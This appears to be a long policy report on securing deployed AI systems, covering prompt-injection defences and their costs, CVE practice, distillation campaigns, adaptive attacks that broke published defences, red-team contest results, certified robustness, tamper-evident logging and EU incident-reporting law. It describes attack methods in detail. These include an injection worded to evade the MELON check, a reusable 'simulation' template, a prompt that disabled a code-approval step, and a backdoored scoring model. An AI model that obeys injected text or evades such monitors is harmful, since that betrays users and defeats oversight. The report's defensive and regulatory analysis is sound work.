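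With CaMeL, agents complete substantially fewer tasks and use more tokens. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it in October 2026 on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. This is partly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing what its tools return. An earlier paper, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), measured token use with the older GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

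On a separate set of tasks with planted injections, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the attackers' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed the injected instructions in 36.1% and 24.6% of cases without CaMeL. The undefended rates were 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Buyers of the stronger models might therefore question giving up 13 points of performance, but the researchers respond that a zero on a fixed set of attacks does not mean immunity. They cite a large test in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

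The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, one agent read a poisoned database and correctly treated its contents as data. The coordinating agent then pasted a summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The system was insecure even though each agent met CaMeL's security standard. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by under one point for the two strongest models.

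At the end of 2026, developers can largely prevent injected text from controlling an agent's actions if they accept a less capable agent, but they can't yet prevent it from distorting what the agent reports. The bank could tolerate this risk in a chatbot that reads a customer's question and looks up that customer's own account. It should be more careful with an agent that reads documents from outsiders and can also make payments.

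### What a CVE entry can record

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international programme that gives each publicly known security flaw a number and a short public record, so that customers, suppliers and government agencies can be sure they mean the same flaw. The number does not indicate how urgent the flaw is. Organisations authorised by the programme assign the numbers. The product's maker usually has the first opportunity, and Microsoft assigned the number for EchoLeak.

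The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak clearly meets this definition, and the rules forbid refusing a CVE number merely because a product uses AI. But EchoLeak's CVE entry has no version number, because Copilot exists only as a service on Microsoft's servers, so a security team can't compare the entry with a list of installed software. The description is a single sentence about "Ai command injection" and doesn't say which safeguards failed.

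Microsoft classified the flaw as a general injection weakness, in which software fails to neutralise "special elements" such as punctuation that a database reads as part of a command. That description fits the unfiltered link but not the instructions in the e-mail, which were in ordinary English. A newer class covers prompt injection specifically. According to its definition in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a model often has no way to identify malicious instructions.

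The rules also treat the parts of the attack differently. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, so fooling the classifier would probably not have received a number by itself, though the faulty link filter probably would have. Under another rule, products that inherit a flaw from an underlying component each get their own number if there is a secure way to use that component, and share one number if there is not. Anyone who thinks there is no secure way to give a language model untrusted text could read this as a case for a single entry covering every chatbot, but such an entry would not be useful. In practice, companies and researchers file entries against individual applications.

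NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, defends that practice in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that a CVE number should help users find and repair a particular fault, whereas susceptibility to hostile prompts is common to all such models. Its one possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the backdoor is in a specific file that users can identify and remove. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, which found that most problems arise in applications and not in models. This is sensible for a catalogue of repairs, but a supervisor who relied on it would learn little about how easily a given model follows injected instructions.

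Companies also differ in what they report. OpenAI (2025) generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, in which users use prompts to get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI would therefore probably not assign a number to a flaw like EchoLeak in one of its hosted products, although the CVE programme can have another body assign one once the flaw is public. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) surveyed 264 AI vendors and found that only 64% had any channel for reporting vulnerabilities and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

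In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and both keep quiet until a patch is ready. This assumes that a patch will come. Microsoft had a patch for the route EchoLeak used to send data out of Copilot, but there may be no patch for a weakness in a model's learned behaviour, so it is unclear how long the finder should keep quiet. Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) raised this problem and noted that companies may prefer not to look for flaws they can't fix.

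### A bug that a patch removes

The existing system works much better for faults in the software around a model. If the program that serves the bank's chatbot mixes up two sessions, one customer may see another's conversation. The model is working normally, and an engineer can fix the program.

GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing for prompt injection includes an example from August 2026 involving Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for AI agents. One tool runs Python code after a person approves it. Another runs other tools in batches and passes their settings along. An attacker's prompt could use the batch tool to pass a setting that switched off the approval step, so the code would run on the agent's computer without anyone's consent. Version 0.8.5 fixed this.

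The attack arrived in a prompt, but the fault was in the code that allowed a prompt to switch off a safeguard. After the update, a hostile document may still cause the model to request the same action, but a person has to approve it. The entry lists the product, the affected versions and the remedy, which is what a security team needs. Security law should also be easy to apply. Someone who used the bug to run code on the bank's computers would have broken into them in the ordinary sense, and a cybersecurity agency could tell the bank to install the update.

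### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy a model without breaking any of the software's safeguards. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, without seeing the original model's weights, by sending that model a very large number of questions.

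In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers went through resellers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% |
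| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% |

The three figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges, which agrees with Anthropic's total of "over 16 million". The average is about 690 per account, low enough that many could have passed for ordinary heavy users. This average is rough because one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

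The arithmetic is consistent, but the counts and the attribution depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic cites internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but its post does not include the logs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the figures to the company. Anthropic also argues that the developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, and Anthropic has an interest in the claim because it competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips.

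Vulnerability disclosure would probably not catch these campaigns. By NVIDIA's reasoning, a model that answers questions is working as designed, and any weakness lies in how the service controls access or how much detail it returns. There is at least one precedent for giving this kind of weakness a CVE entry. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* identifies only one entry about a machine learning model as of September 2022, for Proofpoint's spam filter, which attackers could copy to learn how to get past it. A company can sometimes make such copying harder by withholding scores and probabilities, but it can't withhold a chatbot's answers, since customers pay for them.

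The legal position is less clear. Anthropic alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions but names no statute. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the dispute in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A court might decide either way about someone who opens an account under a false name, because they obtain access by deception but receive only what other customers could get. A claim for breach of contract would be simpler, though Anthropic might struggle to enforce it against a foreign company that bought access through resellers.

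A cybersecurity agency could pass on the warning signs that Anthropic says it has shared with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, but there would be no faulty program for the agency to order anyone to repair. Each request can look harmless, and Anthropic detects the copying from the pattern across hundreds of accounts. It has also tightened identity checks on the types of account that the resellers exploited most. Banks already do similar work, overseen mainly by financial supervisors, when they check customers' identities and look for suspicious payment patterns.

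## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The EchoLeak researchers worded their e-mail to get past Microsoft's classifier. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Developers often test their defences on a fixed list of older attacks instead, which takes less work and makes the defences look much stronger.

### Twelve published defences, tested again

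*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

Some of the defences target jailbreaks and others prompt injection. They work in four ways, and the table gives one example of each.

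| Type of defence | How it works | Example | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Markers and extra instructions remind the model whose text to obey | Spotlighting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Training | Developers train the model on sample attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | A second model screens text for attacks | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
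| Hidden check | Software runs a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The figures for PIGuard and MELON are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing some text, scoring how close it came to working, and keeping the best attempts to revise. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find helpful changes of wording, though the researchers consider them unreliable for language models. Reinforcement learning rewards an attacking model for getting closer to its goal and adjusts its weights accordingly. In the search method, a language model rewrites the more promising of its earlier attempts, here up to 800 times per scenario. In the fourth method, people devised the attacks.

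MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from a document and not from the user. The search method beat MELON 76% of the time on one of Meta's Llama models, even without any information about this check. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it learned to write injections that told the agent to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

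The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini are the best argument against fixed lists. The researchers tested it with no added defence and with each of seven defences, and the fixed attack never succeeded. Adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. A buyer who saw only the fixed test could not have chosen between the seven defences or known whether any of them was worth having.

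Some of the filters also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 74% without a filter and 39% with PIGuard.

For the human test, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search method succeeded in 69%. This somewhat overstates people's advantage, because it compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search method. Newer models probably also make better automated attackers.

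Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured attackers. For example, the search method had access to a filter's confidence score for detecting an attack, which a stranger sending an e-mail would not have. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which would have defeated the attack in most of the scenarios. The results are therefore strong evidence against filters, extra instructions and training on known attacks, but they provide little evidence about designs that limit what a deceived model can do.

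### The same mistake with images

Researchers working on image classifiers learned this lesson earlier. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. The doctored loan application is the same kind of attack, using a form instead of an image.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts several rounds in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined seven defences from a single conference that seemed to work because they obscured the calculations that attack programs rely on. The classifiers still made the same mistakes, and an attacker could find them by calculating differently. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks. All but one were less robust than reported, often by more than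 10 percentage points.

Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier. Image researchers had programs that could find attacks reliably with little computation. Nothing comparable exists for language models, which is partly why developers relied on fixed lists of attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already got past all eight agent defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

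### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness offers a way out of this cycle. Instead of searching for attacks, the developer proves that no attack below a certain size can change the model's answer. One well-known method for images is randomized smoothing, which works as follows:

1. Software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation, σ.

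2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the system's answer.

3. The developer estimates p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and uses the low end of the estimate to be safe.

If all the other labels together have a probability of at most 1 − p, the certified radius is

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, a noise level of σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 give a radius of about 1.16.

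The formula works because altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds still overlap. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the winning label's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). At a distance of 0.58, half the radius, that is at least 88%. At 1.16, the full radius, it could fall to 50%, and another label might win.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a scale where each number in the image runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one number from 0 to 1 and stay within the radius, but not two, because the distance would then be 1.41. If the attacker spread the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each number could move by only about 0.003, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A sticker on a road sign would normally be far outside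 the radius.

The guarantee also depends on the estimate of p. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, a developer would need about 688 noisy copies that all got the same label. Even then, the certificate applies only to that image, and it guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so the label could still be wrong. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs. Certification software can also have faults. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

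For language models, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a small change. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The EchoLeak e-mail was not a slightly altered version of an existing message. A bank could define a distance between loan applications more easily, but applicants who lie about their income have no reason to keep the change small.

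### How often attacks on agents succeed now

Without certificates, the best evidence comes from large contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants planted text in something the agent would read, such as an e-mail or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

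Every model failed sometimes. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look much worse when counted by scenario, as participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

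The attackers also didn't need a new idea each time. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-round attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess, but might get several rounds with the same agent, which the contest did not allow.

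Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from the company's later contest, in November 2026. Among 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Buyers at the end of 2026 could therefore still choose a model on which attacks succeeded almost 40 times as often as on another. The models and tasks had changed since the earlier contest, so comparing the two ranges doesn't measure progress.

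Fixed attacks have become even less informative for the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised a request in a set way almost never worked. Most successes came from programs that revised their attempts in response to the model's answers.

### Why a 99% pass rate is weak evidence

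Suppose the bank's chatbot resists 99% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough. If the chatbot resisted 99.9% of attacks, the attacker's chance would fall to about 10%, but an attacker could use a program to make 1,000 attempts and raise it back to about 63%.

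Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which can be compared with the formula.

| Attempts | Predicted from the first attempt | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but greatly overestimates attackers' success at 100. This is probably because some scenarios were quickly breached and others hardly ever were, so extra attempts on the hard ones added few successes. This offers the bank limited reassurance, since attackers can look for the easy scenarios.

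An average across settings also hides where those scenarios occur. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

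### Robustness tests and penetration tests

Companies already hire specialists to try to break into their computers within agreed limits and report how they did it, a practice called penetration testing. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a language model's defences has more in common with penetration testing than with research on image classifiers, because the best attacks often come from experts who tailor them to one defence. A cybersecurity agency would therefore find much of the job familiar, but it would have to interpret the results differently.

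| | Penetration test | Robustness test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Named computers and programs | A model with particular settings, tools and safeguards, in chosen scenarios |
| Repeatability | An exploit usually works again until someone fixes the flaw | The same attack may work on one run and fail on the next |
| Expiry | When the systems change or someone discovers a new flaw | When the model, settings or tools change, or attackers find a new technique |

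The scope of a model test can easily be too narrow, for example if it covers only attacks made in a single message. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared these with attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about 35 points against Amazon's Nova Lite, so testers can't estimate the rate for a conversation by adding a margin to the single-message result.

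Results are harder to repeat because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an inspector tries a reported attack once and it fails, that does not show that the vulnerability has been fixed.

The payment card industry's security standard requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. That is a sensible starting point for deciding when a model's test results expire, provided that "significant change" includes changes to settings. Cisco found that switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks over a conversation by about 45 percentage points. A bank that tested the model with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money would be relying on a result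 for a different system, even though the model's name and version number had stayed the same.

### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator can reasonably ask for evidence that capable people who understood a language model's defence tried hard to break it, but not for proof that the model will resist every attack. As Nasr and colleagues put it, testing can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

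A useful report on the bank's chatbot would identify the exact model, settings, tools and safeguards, and state what the testers knew, how long they had and how many attempts they made. It should give the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts, with separate figures for each serious outcome, such as revealing another customer's balance. The bank should also repeat the test without the defence, to see whether the defence made a difference, and measure how many ordinary questions the chatbot still answers with the defence switched on.

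The number of attempts matters most when a defence blocks every attack in a test. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation also assumes later attackers will be no better than the testers.

People should also check a sample of the results by hand. Automated graders are often models, and an attacking program can learn to get high scores from them without carrying out a successful attack. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model got high scores just by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it.

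Some attacks will probably succeed, so the regulator should also ask what a hijacked chatbot could reach. A cybersecurity agency can check this with an ordinary penetration test that assumes the attacker already controls the model's output. But as with the retrained loan model, a banking supervisor is better placed to judge how many failures are tolerable.

The obvious objection to any official test is that developers will train on it. The results for MetaSecAlign suggest that a model can learn to resist the attacks on a published list without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. Collecting more attacks may not help. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated.

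Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. Dziemian and colleagues give each developer the attacks made on its models, which helps the developer improve the models but makes those attacks less useful for the next test. They address this by repeating the contest with new scenarios and current models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rounds took place in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August.

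A regulator could combine these approaches by publishing a fixed set of attacks as a minimum and keeping a changing set for its own testers. Failing the published set would be good evidence of a weak defence, but passing it would be only slight evidence of a strong one. The private tests would need skilled attackers, who are expensive. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, put the prize money for the company's new contest at $300,000, compared with $40,000 for the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Because the private attacks would change every year, a company whose score improved could not be sure whether its model had become more secure or the test had become easier.

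## Logs, version records and incident reports for deployed systems

A robustness test describes a system as it was on the day of the test. If the bank's chatbot gives one customer's balance to another four months later, an investigator has to find out what the system consisted of by then and what it did. A production audit is meant for this. It checks a system in actual use, using records of which model version did what, when and on whose behalf.

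EU law requires some companies to keep records of deployed systems and to report serious failures within hours or days. The laws have different triggers and start dates. The July 2026 amendments delayed the AI Act's logging duties until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

An ordinary web server log records the time of each request, the sender's internet address, the page requested and a code for whether the server answered. When the chatbot leaks a balance, that code will normally indicate success. In such a log, an EchoLeak attack would have looked like an employee's question followed by an image loading from a Microsoft address. The e-mail that caused the attack would not appear, because Copilot fetched that e-mail after the question arrived.

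An investigator therefore needs records from inside the AI system, linked by a common identifier for each request.

| Record | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, ideally with a hash of the weights in use | Whether the approved model was running |
| System instructions (the developer's standing text) and settings | Whether someone had changed the chatbot's rules or switched off a safeguard |
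| Inputs | What the customer typed or the applicant declared |
| Retrieved documents | Whether a stranger's text was in the prompt |
| Tool calls and their results | Which accounts the system looked up, or what it sent |
| Permissions at the time | Whether it had the right to do so, and on whose behalf |
| Outputs, before and after filtering | What the model wrote and what the customer saw |
| Human approvals | Who agreed to an action, and what they saw when they agreed |

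A missing log entry can also be evidence of an attack. The bug in Amazon's agent tools let a prompt switch off the approval step, so an attack would have appeared in the logs as a command with no recorded approval. The bank's scoring model needs fewer records because it retrieves no documents and calls no tools. It should be enough to keep the form, the weights, the score, the cut-off and any decision by a loan officer.

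Even a company that makes logging software can be unsure which records to keep. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the law's requirements to a product that collects security logs and uses a language model to choose responses to alerts. The product already had audit logs and real-time alerts, but its makers had not defined which fields they would need as evidence for a report to the authorities, or how long to keep them. Most of the gaps identified in the paper were similar, in that a safeguard worked but lacked the documentation to prove it.

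A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems. It describes common capabilities and requirements for recording events and a shared structure for the information, and companies are meant to use it with a risk management system. That probably leaves each company much of the choice about which events to record, so two banks could follow the standard and still keep different records. In the EU, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

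### Protecting the log

Someone who breaks in to change a model has a reason to change the log as well. Koutidis and colleagues list tampered logs among the threats to their own product. A common protection is a hash chain, in which the hash of each record also depends on the record before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two and H is the hash function. If an intruder edits record 500, its hash and every hash after it will change.

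An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from record 500 onwards. The bank therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the intruder can't reach, such as an outside timestamping service. If it does so every hour, the intruder can rewrite only the records made since the last hash was sent without leaving a mismatch.

A related method arranges the hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs until one remains. The bank can prove that a record belongs to a log of a million by disclosing about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The bank can therefore show a court one customer's record without revealing the others.

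These methods reveal changes made after a record was written, but they don't detect a record that was false when it was written. If the scoring service copies a version name from its settings into the log, it will still record "version 4.2" after someone has swapped the weights. A separate program should compute the hash from the weights the service has loaded.

### Why running the system again may not settle the matter

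One way to check a disputed result is to repeat it. This usually works for the scoring model if the bank has kept the weights and the form, since together they give the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Language models normally choose each token partly at random. Developers can set a model to always choose the most probable token, but its answers to the same question may still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a Qwen model with this setting was asked one question 1,000 times. It gave 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

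The answers differed because of other traffic on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the most probable token. Every later token is then computed from different text. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the rewritten calculations raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds, a slowdown that few providers will accept for every customer.

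By the time someone investigates an incident, the model involved may have been replaced or withdrawn. A bank that rents its chatbot's model over the internet often calls it by a general name, and the provider can switch that name to a newer model without telling anyone. A record of the name is then weak evidence of which model gave an answer, and the bank can't rerun a model that the provider has withdrawn.

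Privacy law limits replay in another way. A complete log of the chatbot copies everything customers have told it, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. One solution is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and put only a keyed hash in the chain. A plain hash would be unsafe for something like an income, since anyone could hash every plausible figure and look for a match. Destroying the keys later makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact, but nobody can then replay that conversation.

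### Checking which model gave an answer

If the bank holds the weights, it can check which model it is running by comparing their hash with the one the developer signed. If it rents the model, it has to infer this from the model's answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared answers to the same prompts from a commercial service and a trusted copy of the model, using a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from one source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, such as compressed weights. The researchers also tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. A provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in setting it up, so a detectable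 difference does not prove deception.

A dishonest provider could make a model substitution harder to detect by compressing the model slightly or swapping it for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, found that tests based only on text are less reliable in these cases. Tests that use the model's token probabilities work better, but many services don't reveal those probabilities.

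Checks become much more accurate if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025), the provider and the checker use the same seed, the number that determines the random choices. The checker then compares each token with what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen, allowing for rounding. Given up to 300 tokens from each model, this method could tell a heavily compressed model from the original more than 99.9% of the time. A variant that also uses small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) stores 258 bytes of such fingerprints for every 32 tokens and made no errors in the paper's own tests for altered models, prompts or numerical precision.

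All four methods require a trusted copy of the model, or at least trusted answers from it. The bank won't have a trusted copy of a closed model, so an auditor with access at the developer would have to do the checking. Tests of ordinary answers would also probably miss a backdoor.

### Which EU duties already apply

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, including the time of each use and the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, it doesn't mention the model version or the inputs, although it would be hard to trace much without them.

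Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to retain the logs they control. Both must keep them for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

None of these three articles applies to the bank yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act in July and moved their application dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) indicates that the first date covers credit scoring.

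The timing of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The amendments did not postpone either article, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an online tracker, lists both as applicable to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until the later dates. Article 111(2), also amended, exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. Together, these provisions probably mean that few incidents must be reported under Article 73 before December 2027.

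The exemption also has no general end date. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline, in August 2030. A scoring model the bank already uses could stay outside all these duties for years, as long as its design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new loans would count as such a change. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

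The EU's cybersecurity laws are further along. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main requirements start in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under Article 14 since September 2026. The NIS2 directive covers organisations in important sectors, such as energy and cloud computing, through national laws that member states had to pass by October 2024. For banks, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces NIS2's reporting rules and has applied since January 2025.

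In the timetable, a CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office for systems it supervises | Serious incident linked, or probably linked, to a high-risk system | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since August 2026; in practice probably from December 2027 |
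| CRA, Article 14 | Manufacturer to the CSIRT and ENISA | Actively exploited vulnerability in a product | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | September 2026 |
| CRA, Article 14 | Manufacturer to the CSIRT and ENISA | Severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month after the 72-hour report | September 2026 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisation to the CSIRT or national authority | Significant incident affecting its services | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month after the 72-hour report | October 2024, subject to national law |
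| DORA, Article 19 | Bank to its financial supervisor | Major computer-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; 72 hours after the first report; a month after the second | January 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data to the data protection authority | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness | May 2018 |

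*Article 73* covers serious incidents, meaning those in which a system's failure has led to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The CRA and NIS2 also cover incidents that could cause serious damage but haven't yet done so.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

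### Altered weights from a supplier

Suppose that in 2028 the bank buys a new scoring system from a software company and runs it on its own computers. Shortly before release, intruders break into the supplier and replace the model's weights. The altered model scores nearly everyone correctly, but it passes any applicant with a certain loan purpose and postcode. The supplier signs the release without noticing the change, so the signature is valid when the bank checks it.

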